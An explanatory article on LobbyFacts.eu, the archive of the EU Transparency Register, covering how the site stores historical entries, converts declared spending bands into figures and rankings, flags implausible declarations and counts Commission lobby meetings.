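# LobbyFacts.eu: how it archives, counts and ranks EU lobbying

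## What LobbyFacts is and how it archives the EU lobby register

LobbyFacts.eu is a free online database of organisations that lobby the institutions of the European Union. Two campaign groups run it, the Brussels-based Corporate Europe Observatory and the German LobbyControl. Most of its data comes from the EU Transparency Register, an official list in which companies, trade associations, consultancies, NGOs and others describe their own lobbying. The register's website gives each organisation's current entry, while LobbyFacts also keeps earlier entries, back to February 2012, which according to LobbyFacts nobody else offers.

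### The official register

According to the timeline of the Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025), which runs the register, the European Parliament and the European Commission opened their joint register in 2011, and the Council, where national governments sit, became an observer in 2014. The Council became a full partner under a new agreement in 2021. The Transparency Register Management Board's *Annual report on the functioning of the Transparency Register 2022* records an increase from 5,431 registrants in 2012 to 12,425 at the end of 2022. Of those 12,425, 8,244 promoted their own or their members' interests, 676 were intermediaries (mostly consultancies and law firms lobbying for paying clients) and 3,505 represented no commercial interest.

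The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021) defines lobbying broadly, to include any activity meant to influence EU policy, law or decisions. This covers an organisation that commissions an opinion poll or an open letter for that purpose, even if it never meets an official. The definition excludes national governments, foreign embassies, intergovernmental organisations, political parties and churches, but includes offices that churches set up to deal with the EU. It also excludes lawyers defending a client in a proceeding and individuals acting purely for themselves.

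The three institutions call the register mandatory, while LobbyFacts' owners call the same arrangement voluntary. Lobbying without registering is not an offence, but the institutions restrict unregistered lobbyists' access. In 2022 an unregistered lobbyist could not meet a Commissioner, a member of a Commissioner's personal staff or a head of department, get a long-term badge for the Parliament, or speak at a committee hearing there. For Members of the Parliament, meeting only registered lobbyists was just a recommendation. An organisation that could do without the restricted access could therefore stay off the register, and LobbyFacts would then have no data on it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025) gives the example of MCC Brussels, a think tank that had operated without registering.

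An entry names the organisation, the person legally responsible for it and the person in charge of its EU relations. It sets out the organisation's goals, its memberships and the EU laws it is trying to influence. It estimates how many full-time posts go into the lobbying, counting each person at 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Then comes the money, which most registrants give as a range and not as an exact sum. (Non-commercial registrants have declared a total budget instead since September 2021.)

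Registrants enter nearly all of this data themselves. The institutions supply the rest, which is the names of people with Parliament access passes, seats on Commission expert groups and meetings with senior Commission officials. Registrants are responsible for accuracy, and the Secretariat, which had ten full-time staff in 2022, has limited capacity to check entries. It made 4,238 targeted quality checks that year and found the data satisfactory in 44 per cent of them. Staff pick entries that already look wrong, so this isn't an error rate for the whole register, but it does suggest that a bad entry can stay in the register until somebody complains. The EU's auditors have since recommended better data checks, according to The Brussels Times' *Auditors slam EU's untransparent transparency register*.

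### The people behind LobbyFacts

Complaints about entries in the register often come from LobbyFacts. In September 2022 its two owners sent the institutions a list of 431 entries that they believed inflated the registrants' spending or misdescribed whose interests they represented. The Secretariat checked all of them and found that 3 per cent were correct. Registrants satisfactorily corrected another 59 per cent, and the Secretariat removed the remaining 38 per cent.

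The complaint coincided with a relaunch of the site. In *LobbyFacts, relaunched EU data website, reveals major companies have increased lobby spending*, Corporate Europe Observatory advertised a faster site with more functions and presented its filters, rankings and sorting as a way to spot implausible entries. As an example, the group said that 36 of the 51 registrants declaring €4.5 million or more had probably got the figure wrong. The problem has since shrunk, but in LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), the site's owners still set aside at least 16 implausibly high declarations out of 189 corporate spenders at €1 million or above.

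The project is much older than the relaunch. Friends of the Earth Europe was once a third partner, and IBTimes UK's *EU's Biggest Spending Lobbyists are Revealed* carried an early LobbyFacts ranking, which put the tobacco company Philip Morris International first at €5 million to €5.25 million. Friedrich Lindenberg wrote the original code, and Stefan Marsiske maintained and extended it. Vincent Penesich later rewrote it and added what LobbyFacts calls the "historical dimension". The code is open source under the AGPL licence, which lets anyone inspect and reuse it.

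The owners of LobbyFacts campaign for a legally binding register with real sanctions, for the Commission to publish lobby meetings held by its lower-ranking officials as well, and for every registrant to declare an annual lobbying spend. The 2026 report goes further and calls for "firewalls" to keep polluting industries and Big Tech away from decisions that affect them. This advocacy probably doesn't taint the data on current entries much, since anyone can compare them with the official pages. An entry from 2014 has no official page to compare with, so users have to trust the archive.

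### From daily file to datacard

Every day, the register's operators publish a file of its entries in XML, a text format that labels each item so that a program can find it. LobbyFacts has collected these files since February 2012, and each one records the entries as they stood that day. LobbyFacts refreshes its website once a day, after the new file appears, so the lag behind the register's own website is short. LobbyFacts' *Disclaimer* gives this lag as the likely reason when the two websites briefly disagree.

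An organisation keeps the same registration number for as long as its registration lasts, which lets LobbyFacts link one day's snapshot to the next. LobbyFacts gathers the history under that number on a single page, called the datacard. The number also appears in the page's web address after the letters "rid"; Meta's is 28666427835-74. The top of the datacard shows the latest declared lobbying costs and the numbers of lobbyists, pass holders and high-level Commission meetings. Further down, it shows the costs over the years and lists everyone who has held a Parliament pass for the organisation, with current passes in bold.

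According to its data protection statement, LobbyFacts does not publish registrants' phone numbers. It also removes the office address of any consultancy that declares one full-time lobbyist or fewer, in case the address is someone's home. It keeps the rest of the data indefinitely. The legal grounds it cites are a "legitimate interest" under EU data protection law and national exceptions for journalism and public archives.

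The archive also preserves mistakes. LobbyFacts' datacard for *ASTRIUM Space Transportation (AST)*, a rocket maker, places the company's head office at Les Mureaux in French Guiana, but Les Mureaux is a town near Paris. Someone at the company may have picked the wrong menu option, or the error may have arisen when the data was copied.

### Three dates that are easy to confuse

Each figure on a datacard has three dates, and most misreadings of the archive come from confusing them. The first is the snapshot date, when LobbyFacts copied the file. The second is the date the registrant last updated its entry, which may be many months earlier because the rules require an update only once a year. The third is the financial year in which the organisation spent the money, which must be the most recent one that had closed when it registered or made its annual update.

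A company that keeps its books by calendar year and updates its entry every March declares its 2024 spending in March 2025. Every daily snapshot until the next update shows that same figure, so some 365 snapshots contain only one observation of the company's spending. A reader who opens the datacard in February 2026 sees a "current" figure for spending that began more than two years earlier.

Astrium's card has the same gap on a smaller scale. The company first registered on 15 May 2012, but the €1,125,000 on its card covers January to December 2011. A chart would put that money in 2012 if it used snapshot dates and in 2011 if it used financial years. LobbyFacts' owners are not always careful about this distinction. At the relaunch, Corporate Europe Observatory announced that the total for the 50 top-declaring companies had risen from roughly €90 million in 2015 to almost €120 million "in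 2022". It published that in September 2022, when companies with calendar-year accounts still had over three months of their financial year left. The years compared must therefore be snapshot years, and most of the money must be from earlier years.

ASD, the trade association of Europe's aerospace and defence manufacturers, shows how hard it can be to read a trend from lobbying figures. It registered on 30 January 2012, just before the archive starts, so any spending in its first archived entries predates the archive. An older copy of its datacard, LobbyFacts' *AeroSpace and Defence Industries Association of Europe (ASD)*, gives €200,000 to €299,999 for the financial year 2019, with twelve people making up three full-time posts. Slides from Dataharvest (2025), a conference for investigative journalists, give €500,000 to €699,999. However, the slides count ASD together with ASD-Eurospace,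 its space-industry arm, which may account for some of the increase. Comparing such figures requires checking which year each belongs to and whether both cover the same organisation.

### Gaps, removals and second numbers

The archive has one large gap, with data stopping at 19 September 2021 and resuming on 13 May 2022. The register moved to a new form on 20 September 2021, and every registrant had to rewrite its entry to fit. The daily files lacked some registrants' financial data until 13 May 2022, so LobbyFacts decided to show nothing from that period. That seems the right decision, because a registrant that had not finished rewriting its entry could otherwise have looked like one that had stopped spending.

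During the gap, the Secretariat extended the deadline for rewriting entries to 30 April 2022 and then removed 1,496 registrants. They appear in the last snapshot before the gap but not in the first one after it. Some had presumably given up lobbying in Brussels and others had just missed the deadline, but you can't tell which from the archive alone.

Organisations that return to the register after being removed create a further difficulty. They may apply again, but the Transparency Register Management Board specifies that they then get a new identification number. Each LobbyFacts datacard is tied to one number, so the organisation's history is split between an old card that stops and a new one that makes it look like a newcomer. LobbyFacts puts these duplicates at several hundred, from this and earlier re-registrations, and describes linking them as work in progress. They should have little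 effect on a total for a single day, provided the old entry was removed before the new one appeared. They are a serious problem for anyone counting arrivals and departures or following one company over ten years, and searching by name as well as by number is the obvious precaution.

The archive is most useful when a registrant disappears from the register for good, as several Russian ones did after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. On 2 June 2022 the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, barred registered Russian companies from its buildings, as Agence Europe's *Russian company representatives banned from European Parliament* (2022) reported. On 12 July the register's Management Board told the Secretariat to investigate all registrants with headquarters in Russia, because they might be damaging the register's reputation, and to suspend their entries during the investigation. The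 Secretariat opened ten cases and had closed seven by the end of the year. Two registrants got their entries back, and the other five withdrew or were removed.

The annual report gives no names. Peter Teffer obtained some through a freedom-of-information request to the Council. The letters released in Teffer's *Russian interest representatives* went to seven organisations, including the aluminium producer Rusal, Novolipetsk Steel and the antivirus firm Kaspersky. The Ukrainian outlet Texty found in *EU Transparency Register* that Gazprom, Lukoil and Rusal had disappeared from the official site by early 2023, but Kaspersky was still on it.

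Corporate Europe Observatory presents LobbyFacts as the place where people can still find out who these Russian lobbies were, what they did in Brussels and when they left. That is largely fair. A few headline numbers survive elsewhere. Before the war, Transparency International EU's *From Russia with Lobbying* listed 16 Russian registrants, with Gazprom at €900,000, nine Parliament passes and seven meetings. But it has only one undated line per organisation, while LobbyFacts has a series of dated entries. LobbyFacts is weaker on when the lobbies left, because the invasion falls in the middle of its 2021–22 gap. If a Russian company withdrew in the first eleven weeks of the war, the last entry shown is from the previous September, so the record can only place its departure within a period of nearly eight months. Daily files can date the suspensions ordered in July 2022, which came after the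 gap.

There are smaller gaps too, including some from 2013. Since January 2020 the daily files have also left out the names of the person legally responsible for each registrant and the person in charge of its EU relations, so LobbyFacts cannot archive them. Anyone tracing a lobbyist's career after that date has to rely mainly on the lists of Parliament pass holders, and a head of EU affairs who never applied for a pass may not appear in the archive.

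## How spending bands become a figure and a rank

Companies declare their lobbying costs as a range, such as €400,000 to €499,999, so anyone who wants to add up or rank these costs must first turn each range into a single number. Which number they choose can change the result a good deal. Other registrants don't declare lobbying costs, because the register asks for three kinds of financial information.

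### What each registrant declares

The official tables are in an annex to the 2021 agreement on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database. Companies, trade associations and others that promote their own or their members' interests choose one of 33 bands for their yearly lobbying costs. The lowest is "less than €10,000", and the bands get wider as the sums grow. They are €100,000 wide between €100,000 and €1 million, and €1 million wide between €7 million and €10 million. The top band is €10 million or more, so Meta's "€10 million+" could mean €10 million or €20 million.

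Intermediaries declare income instead of costs. They list every client and report what each one paid for lobbying in one of 14 bands, the highest being €1 million or more. Clients must also name their intermediaries and report the cost of each in the same bands, so a contract should appear in two matching entries.

Non-commercial registrants give their exact total budget and their main sources of funding. They must also name any funder who contributes more than both €10,000 and 10 per cent of the budget. None of this shows how much they spend on lobbying. A charity that spent €50 million on animal shelters and €50,000 on lobbying the EU would declare a budget of a little over €50 million.

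Registrants decide for themselves which description fits them. Under the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, legal form alone doesn't determine this, so a non-profit association of profit-making businesses counts as commercial. The European Court of Auditors highlighted this self-declaration in its audit of the register because it determines what a registrant has to disclose. In September 2022 Corporate Europe Observatory counted at least 380 registrants that declared no lobbying budget but probably should have. New organisations can also go without financial figures for up to 24 months. An organisation may therefore have spent money on lobbying even if its datacard shows no spending.

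### How a company reaches its estimate

Under the guidelines, a company should add up its lobbyists' pay, a share of its office costs, its campaigns and events, travel, consultants' fees and part of its membership fees. In one of the guidelines' examples, a company with 25 employees and €100,000 of office costs should count a fifth of those costs, or €20,000, if lobbying takes up five full-time posts. In another, if a trade association spends 60 per cent of its time on lobbying, each member should count 60 per cent of its membership fee.

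Each step involves judgement, so two companies with identical Brussels operations could fall in different bands without either breaking the rules. Trade associations have even more room for judgement, because much of their work is close to lobbying. CropLife Europe, which represents pesticide makers, declares up to €1.5 million and says most of its budget goes on other things, such as scientific studies and promoting debate. LobbyControl objects that some of this could count as lobbying under the register's wide definition.

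The guidelines also let two registrants declare the same money, to avoid underestimating the total. If a company pays a consultancy €100,000 to lobby for it, the company declares the sum as a cost and the consultancy declares it as income, so adding up the whole register would count it twice. LobbyControl leaves consultancies and law firms out of its ranking of big spenders for this reason. Its total still includes both companies and the trade associations they belong to, so it must count some membership fees twice.

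### Lower bound or midpoint

LobbyFacts shows the spending band itself on a company's datacard. When it needs a single number, its documented rule is to use the band's lower bound, not the midpoint. LobbyFacts states this rule for intermediaries, and LobbyControl applies the same rule to companies and trade associations. The €1,125,000 on Astrium's card for 2011 doesn't seem to fit. It is exactly halfway between €1 million and €1.25 million, which looks like a midpoint, although the company may have declared that exact sum.

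The difference matters most for small spenders, because the lower bands are wide in relation to the sums in them:

| Declared band | Lower bound | Midpoint (rounded) | Upper end divided by lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000–24,999 | €10,000 | €17,500 | 2.5 |
| €50,000–99,999 | €50,000 | €75,000 | 2 |
| €100,000–199,999 | €100,000 | €150,000 | 2 |
| €400,000–499,999 | €400,000 | €450,000 | 1.25 |
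| €1,000,000–1,249,999 | €1,000,000 | €1,125,000 | 1.25 |
| €9,000,000–9,999,999 | €9,000,000 | €9,500,000 | 1.11 |
| €10,000,000 or more | €10,000,000 | none | no limit |

The lower bound is the safer number to quote, since the registrant has in effect declared at least that much. A total of lower bounds will nearly always be less than what the registrants meant to declare. Midpoints would probably come closer on average, but the top band, which includes some of the largest spenders, doesn't have one.

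Declarations by Danone, the French food company, show how spending bands make comparisons over time imprecise. An earlier copy of its LobbyFacts datacard, *Danone*, gives €400,000 to €499,999 for 2023. In February 2026 its declaration fell to €50,000 to €99,999. LobbyControl describes this as a drop to one eighth, which is correct by lower bounds (€50,000 against €400,000). By midpoints, the drop is to one sixth (€75,000 against €450,000). If both declarations are accurate, the new figure could be anywhere from about a quarter of the old one (€99,999 against €400,000) to about a tenth (€50,000 against €499,999). Danone declared far less than before, but the bands are too wide to support a figure as exact as "one eighth".

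The new declaration is hard to believe on any of these readings. Danone still has a Brussels office, at least 2.5 full-time equivalent lobbyists and memberships in many trade associations. It also reports paying a consultancy, Acumen Public Affairs, between €50,000 and €99,999 in 2025, and the guidelines require companies to include such fees in their total. Even if the fee was at the bottom of its band and the total at the top of its band, Danone would have just under €50,000 left for everything else, or less than €20,000 per lobbyist before office costs. Acumen's entry for the same period doesn't mention Danone, so one of the two entries is probably wrong.

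### The rule for intermediaries

For a consultancy or law firm, LobbyFacts adds up the lower bound of every client's spending band. It does this because the official totals for intermediaries come in what it calls "ridiculously large" brackets, one of which is €1 million or more. The sum is more precise than the official total, but LobbyFacts says it is likely to be "a major under-estimate".

A hypothetical consultancy has one client in the €200,000–299,999 band, three in the €50,000–99,999 band and six in the €10,000–24,999 band. LobbyFacts would show the sum of the lower bounds, €410,000. The midpoints add up to €580,000 and the upper ends to almost €750,000, so the firm could have earned over 80 per cent more than its datacard shows. This method most understates the revenue of consultancies with many small clients, because a client that pays less than €10,000 has a lower bound of zero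 and presumably adds nothing to the total.

For example, LobbyFacts' datacard *DGA Group Europe SA* lists €5,575,000 for the consultancy DGA Group in 2023, apparently the sum of its clients' lower bounds, and 65.75 full-time equivalent lobbyists. That is about €85,000 per full-time lobbyist, which would have to cover salaries, rent and profit. The headcount may date from a later year than the money, but the figure looks low for a commercial firm, as one would expect from adding up lower bounds.

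The single euro amount can also mislead because LobbyFacts displays it under "Lobbying costs", the label it uses for companies, although for an intermediary it is income from clients. The method also changed in 2021. An older LobbyFacts card, *Hill & Knowlton International Belgium (H+K)*, gives the consultancy's 2019 figure as a band, €1,250,000 to €1,499,999. A chart that runs from such a band to a later sum of client payments may show a jump or a fall unrelated to the firm's business.

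### What a rank means

LobbyFacts lets users sort registrants by measures such as declared spending or the number of high-level Commission meetings. They can also filter the list, for instance to show only organisations with a Brussels office or Parliament access passes. The spending and meeting rankings can differ, because an organisation can spend heavily on campaigns and consultants and still have few meetings with senior officials.

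Non-commercial registrants dropped out of the spending ranking in September 2021, when they stopped declaring lobbying costs. LobbyFacts still shows what they declared before then. It could have ranked them by total budget instead, but that includes spending on things other than lobbying, and would have put a charity that runs animal shelters above Meta. The exclusion is sensible, but it means nobody can use the current ranking to compare what businesses and NGOs spend on lobbying. A business group that wrongly registers as non-commercial also disappears from the ranking.

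Many of the remaining registrants tie because they fall in the same spending band, so their order doesn't show which of them spent more. At the top, the order can depend on how much detail a registrant chooses to give. CEFIC, the European chemical industry's association, has long been first on LobbyFacts with €12.29 million, a sum it specifies in the details of its declaration. Meta appears below it with "€10 million+" but may well spend more.

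Growth rates for companies in the top band have the same weakness. LobbyControl puts Meta's increase since 2020 at 135.29 per cent. That figure compares the lower bounds of two spending bands, €4.25 million and €10 million, so the two decimal places mean very little. Unless Meta volunteers an exact sum, its declared figure can't rise further, however much it spends.

### Entries that look too high

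Errors are a much bigger problem than ties. In 2022, LobbyFacts' owners called 36 of the 51 entries declaring €4.5 million or more implausible. The 36 included all 27 entries at €10 million or more, so a journalist who copied the first 20 names from the raw list would have published only entries the owners considered implausible. The other nine were among the 24 entries between €4.5 million and €10 million.

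In May 2026, LobbyControl set aside 16 of 189 entries. None of the 16 had a Brussels office or a Parliament access pass, and most had few or no high-level Commission meetings and declared very few lobbyists. In some cases, spending had risen sharply from one declaration to the next without any sign of more lobbying, which suggests a mistake in updating the entry. The share of bad entries is much lower than in 2022, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because the later one starts at €1 million and covers only companies and trade associations.

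The idea of such tests is old. In *The Transparency Register*, the political scientists Greenwood and Dreger (2013) examined the 5,513 entries in the register in January 2013. They found that extreme values were less of a problem among organisations that had a Brussels address and said they represented a European interest, but even in this group some lobbyist headcounts were too extreme to add together.

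Failing a single test doesn't prove an error. A company might lobby from Paris or Berlin, or leave the work to consultants, and have neither an office nor a pass in Brussels. An organisation that fails every test and still declares millions is more suspect. The tests are weaker on well-known lobbies, because a large company that doubled its figure by accident would still have the office, the passes and the meetings, and would stay on the list. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU’s lobby league table* (2025) names the 12 suspects it excluded from 175 entries, including the lift maker KONE, the CFA Institute and the Federation of Employers of Ukraine, so readers who disagree can put them back.

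### Entries that look too low

A company that declares too little is harder to find, because it appears further down the ranking or falls below the €1 million cut-off. LobbyControl's clearest example is the European Biogas Association, which declared total lobbying costs of €50,000 to €99,999 for 2024, with 12 full-time equivalent lobbyists. In the same entry, it listed €156,000 in payments to three intermediaries, which is more than its declared total.

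Other cases rest on dividing declared spending by the number of lobbyists. The Italian arms maker Leonardo declares €300,000 to €399,999 and seven full-time equivalent lobbyists, or at most €57,000 each, before paying for its Brussels office. That looks too low for a company with more than 100 high-level Commission meetings since 2014. LobbyControl also doubts the declaration of ASD, the aerospace and defence association, but that case is weaker. ASD declares the same band for only 2.25 full-time equivalents, or at least €133,000 each. The doubt comes mainly from its 14 Parliament passes. ASD explains that 18 of its staff spend between 10 and 50 per cent of their time on lobbying, which is equivalent to between 1.8 and 9 full-time posts. The declared 2.25 is therefore possible, but close to the minimum.

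The best-known correction is Amazon's. In December 2023, when Amazon's entry stood at €2.75 million, LobbyFacts' two owners and the Dutch research group SOMO complained that the company had under-declared its spending for years. Amazon raised the figure to at least €4.5 million in spring 2024 and later to €5 million, according to Cynthia Kroet's Euronews article *Amazon's EU lobbying spend hits €5M* (2024). The increase is 82 per cent, not the 45 per cent Euronews gave, which is the €2.25 million difference as a share of the new figure. The Secretariat also asked Amazon to declare its links with two think tanks, and two consultancies added the company to their client lists. Amazon replied that it updates its entry in line with the guidelines.

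This correction affects every later chart of Amazon's spending, because LobbyFacts' archive keeps the earlier figures as Amazon declared them. LobbyControl reports that Amazon's declared spending rose by €7.25 million between 2020 and 2026, to €9 million. If Amazon was already declaring too little in 2020, as the complaint alleged, its real spending grew by less than that.

### What complaints achieve

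The 2022 complaint ended with nearly every entry on its list corrected or removed. It used data from 18 September, and the Secretariat replied in full about four months later, on 25 January 2023. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Complaint to EU lobby transparency register* (2022), the Secretariat thanked the two groups for their "constructive submissions". It later wrote that the outcome showed the importance of such monitoring.

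A second complaint, in 2025, was much smaller and named 28 registrants. Of these, 17 updated their figures, seven lost their place in the register and four confirmed that their data were correct, according to The Brussels Times' *Major companies found to be misreporting EU lobbying spending*. The campaigners put the resulting changes at €47.745 million:

| Change | Amount |
|---|---|
| Additions to entries | €2,450,000 |
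| Reductions to entries | €23,145,000 |
| Entries removed from the register | €22,150,000 |

Almost 95 per cent of the €47.7 million total was money that registrants had declared and the register then cut or deleted, rather than hidden lobbying. One of the deleted entries belonged to Charleroi Entreprendre, a Belgian business-support organisation that had declared up to €2 million but had no passes or registered meetings. The complaint lowered the register's overall total by nearly €43 million. The additions were small by comparison but involved far more important lobbies. Nestlé added €850,000 and the fertiliser maker Yara €600,000, together more than half of the amount added.

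Neither company faced a penalty, which Corporate Europe Observatory called "pretty shocking". Under the rules, the Secretariat closes a case if the complaint is mainly about inaccurate data and the registrant corrects the data within 20 working days. It can ban an organisation from registering again for up to two years, but only after removing it for breaking the code of conduct. A company that under-declares therefore risks little more than bad publicity and having to correct the figure.

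The campaigners were also puzzled that the Secretariat had not caught such obvious errors. The guidelines may partly explain this. The Secretariat screens every new application before publishing it, but the guidelines mention only that it may check existing entries at any time.

The Secretariat's account of how it handles complaints comes from a case about undeclared links to the food industry, not spending. The European Ombudsman's February 2024 *Decision on how the Secretariat of the EU Transparency Register handled complaints* found maladministration because the Secretariat had accepted two registrants' explanations without investigating enough. The Secretariat argued that it had followed every step of the procedure and that both registrants had cooperated and updated their entries. The European Commission, replying later on its behalf, insisted that the Secretariat does investigate thoroughly,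 within the limits of its powers. It asks registrants for statutes, business documents and correspondence and compares them with public sources such as Belgium's company register and national bank.

These sources can confirm that an organisation exists and roughly how large it is, but they are unlikely to show what it spent on lobbying in Brussels. The Secretariat depends mostly on the registrant's own calculation of that spending. Under the guidelines, registrants are to keep this calculation in case someone asks for it.

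## How registrants are linked to Commission meetings

Lobbyists declare their own spending, but the European Commission officials they meet report the meetings. LobbyFacts copies these records from a Commission dataset and labels each registrant's total "High-level Commission meetings". The total depends on which officials have to publish their meetings, what the rules treat as a meeting and how often the same meeting appears in the data, so a figure such as 451 may be less exact than it looks beside a spending band.

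### The disclosure rules

On 25 November 2014 the European Commission adopted two decisions that required officials to publish their meetings with lobbyists online within two weeks. *Commission Decision 2014/839/EU, Euratom* (2014) covered Commissioners and their cabinets, and *Commission Decision 2014/838/EU, Euratom* (2014) covered Directors-General. Both applied from 1 December.

The decisions defined a meeting as a "bilateral encounter", arranged by either side, to discuss making or implementing EU policy. They excluded chance encounters, purely social ones and meetings within an administrative procedure. That last exclusion would cover antitrust cases, so a company fighting a fine could meet senior officials repeatedly without adding to its total. The decisions also left out national governments and political parties, as the register does, and the formal dialogues with churches, employers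 and unions. Officials could withhold a meeting from publication to protect certain interests, such as sensitive commercial information or market stability.

The Commission replaced both decisions on 4 December 2024. Since 1 January 2025, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) has applied to all staff with "management functions", from the Secretary-General down to heads of unit. These managers may not meet unregistered lobbyists. Its companion, *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024), continues the duty for Commissioners and cabinets. Agence Europe's *Von der Leyen II Commission adopts its internal working rules* cites Daniel Freund, a German Green Member of the European Parliament (MEP), as saying that the old rules covered 400 officials and the new ones add 1,100.

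The new definition drops the word "bilateral", so it more clearly covers a round table with several organisations. Officials must also publish minutes of the main points and positions, and the clause that let them withhold a meeting is gone. But there is a new exemption for meetings where a lobbyist supplies facts, data or expertise that the Commission has specifically requested. A manager who asks a company for technical data may therefore not have to publish the meeting where the company presents it.

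### From a meeting record to a datacard

Each meeting record lists the date, place, official, organisation and subject. According to the European Commission's *Data Protection Notice*, the Commission handles the records in an internal IT system, ATMOS, and takes the organisation's name from the Transparency Register. It then publishes the meeting on the web page of the Commissioner or department, in the organisation's register entry and in a public, downloadable dataset. Minutes appear only on the web pages, so researchers using the dataset have to look them up separately.

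LobbyFacts combines the dataset with the register to identify the organisation, and refreshes the meetings once a week. A meeting can therefore take up to three weeks to appear on a datacard even if the official keeps to the two-week deadline, and LobbyFacts warns that officials sometimes miss it.

The records don't show who represented the organisation, because the rules forbid publishing the names of individual lobbyists, except self-employed ones who register under their own names. The European Ombudsman has urged the Commission to bring back the option of asking lobbyists to disclose their names, for instance when someone requests documents about a meeting.

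Subject lines vary in quality. LobbyFacts' *Green 10 (G10)*, the datacard of a coalition of ten environmental groups, lists 74 meetings. The subject of a March 2024 meeting with Commissioner Wopke Hoekstra, "2040, resilience, industrial decarbonisation deal", is terse but usable. A December 2022 meeting with Commissioner Thierry Breton has "tbc" as its location and "will follow" as its subject.

The Commission stopped sorting meetings by topic in 2024, so anyone counting them by topic has to search these lines for keywords. In *New data, more corporate access?*, written for the campaign group Transparency International EU, Raphaël Kergueno (2025) searched the records from the current Commission's first four months. Only 21 meetings mentioned the Green Deal, the EU's package of climate laws, but at least a third of all meetings concerned climate policy. Searching only for "Green Deal" would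 therefore have greatly understated how often climate policy was discussed.

### What a meeting count counts

The meeting count on a datacard is the number of published meeting records that LobbyFacts has matched to that registrant since December 2014. Each record counts once, so a ten-minute call adds as much as a half-day discussion. If an organisation has re-registered under a new registration number, its meetings may be split between two datacards.

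One conversation can produce several records. On 3 June 2020 two Commissioners' cabinets each published a video call with the Green 10 about chemicals, and both listed the same four participating groups. This was almost certainly one call, but it counts as two in the coalition's total. The card also has two records for 17 February 2020, with the same cabinet member, place and subject. They differ only in that one includes the Commissioner's portfolio. LobbyFacts noticed this problem in July 2024 and suspects that when the Commission edits a published record, LobbyFacts picks up the new version as another meeting. Without these two apparent duplicates, the total would be 72.

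LobbyFacts suggests that duplicates may also arise when a Commissioner and a cabinet member attend the same meeting. Not every such meeting is duplicated, since many records on the Green 10 card list both people together. But for 27 February 2018 there is one record for Commissioner Karmenu Vella alone, on "Environment topics", and another for Vella with a cabinet member, on a longer list of environmental subjects. These could be one meeting or two, and a program that deleted every same-day pair would sometimes delete a real meeting.

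Adding up several registrants' totals creates another kind of double counting. Suppose two cabinets hold a joint call with a carmaker and its trade association, and each cabinet publishes a record naming both organisations. The call adds two meetings to each organisation's datacard, so a researcher who sums the cards to get a figure for the car industry will count the call as four meetings. To avoid this, the researcher would have to download the individual records and compare dates, officials and subjects.

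A company can also lobby the Commission through a trade association without adding to its own meeting total. When BusinessEurope, the main EU employers' federation, meets a Commissioner, the meeting goes on BusinessEurope's card, not on the cards of its member companies, which have included Microsoft. The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* cites Kergueno as saying that smart companies have their trade associations push their positions as well as holding meetings themselves. Crediting every BusinessEurope meeting to Microsoft would be wrong too, since the federation speaks for many other firms and may not have raised Microsoft's concerns. It seems better to report the two totals side by side.

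Coalitions pose the same problem. The four groups on the chemicals call are named only in the subject line of the Green 10's records, so the call may not have counted towards those groups' own meeting totals.

A consultancy's meeting count can be a poor measure of how much it lobbies. LobbyFacts' *Burson Cohn & Wolfe SRL* lists €7,335,000 of lobbying income for 2024, 31.25 full-time equivalent lobbyists and 10 high-level meetings. LobbyFacts' *BUSINESSEUROPE*, from December 2024, lists 31 lobbyists and 451 meetings. The consultancy's count is probably low because consultants often prepare meetings that their clients attend, and the records name the clients.

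### Meetings that never appear

Officials do not publish every meeting they should. LobbyFacts refers to investigations that found unpublished meetings, but nobody knows how many there are, so low totals are hard to interpret. By April 2025, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had published only three meetings in her second term, according to Kergueno. She may have met few lobbyists or published few of the meetings she had.

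Other contacts fall outside the rules. Transparency International EU's *Who has been lobbying the European Commission* mentions the text messages between von der Leyen and the head of the drug company Pfizer during the pandemic. Text messages are hardly an "encounter" in the sense of the decisions, so they would probably not have appeared in the dataset even with full compliance.

The largest omission is lower-ranking staff. LobbyFacts calls the data from the old rules the "tip of the iceberg" because they covered about 400 of more than 30,000 Commission staff, or just over 1 per cent. Adding 1,100 managers raises the share to about 5 per cent. The staff still left out include the policy officers who work on the details of draft laws. A lobbyist who wants to change a technical definition may find one of them more useful than a Commissioner. Freund wants the ban on meeting unregistered lobbyists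 to cover everyone at the Commission who works on political matters, not only managers.

### The break in 2025

The extension to managers makes totals from before and after January 2025 hard to compare. Kergueno counted 5,813 meetings from the start of the new Commission in December 2024 to early April 2025, against 2,183 in a similar period of the previous term. Most of this 2.7-fold increase could come from managers whose meetings were not published before, rather than from more lobbying.

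LobbyFacts' totals appear to include the managers. Its project description says the data have covered officials with "management" functions since 1 January 2025, but its disclaimer and the note above the Green 10's meetings still mention only Commissioners, cabinets and Directors-General. Only the project description mentions the new rule, so the other two texts are probably out of date.

BusinessEurope's total weakly supports this reading. The group averaged about 45 meetings a year up to December 2024. Euronews (2025), citing an analysis by campaign groups, reported a total of 467 by late February 2025. That is 16 more in about eleven weeks, a faster pace than before. But a new Commission had just taken office, and lobbyists may have been keen to introduce themselves.

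The label "High-level Commission meetings" is misleading for recent years because a head of unit is a middle manager. A datacard total now combines ten years of meetings with some 400 senior officials and a shorter period of meetings with about 1,500 officials. A company that began lobbying in 2025 can have a higher total than one that was active in 2016 partly because more of its meetings are public.

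Researchers can avoid the break by counting only meetings held by the ranks that both sets of rules cover. The news publisher Table.Media did this for cabinets, and *Who gets access to the EU Commission* (The Good Lobby, 2026) reports the results. Companies accounted for 40 per cent of cabinet meetings, trade associations for 29 per cent and NGOs for 16 per cent. The NGO share had been 22 per cent in von der Leyen's first term. This fall is better evidence of a change in access than any rise in the overall total, because the extra managers can't have caused it.

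### Integrity Watch and its 500 organisations

Transparency International EU runs a similar free website, Integrity Watch EU, which updates its meeting data daily and also covers MEPs. For the Commission, it combines meeting records with the register, much as LobbyFacts does, and counts each organisation at a meeting separately.

LobbyFacts can't reliably link the Parliament's meetings to the register. Kergueno (2026) explains in *Who really has the EU's ear?* that MEPs don't always use an organisation's official name. His employer appears under variants such as "Transparency EU" and "TI Europe", and only slightly over half of MEPs consistently use the registered name. A search for one spelling will miss meetings listed under the others.

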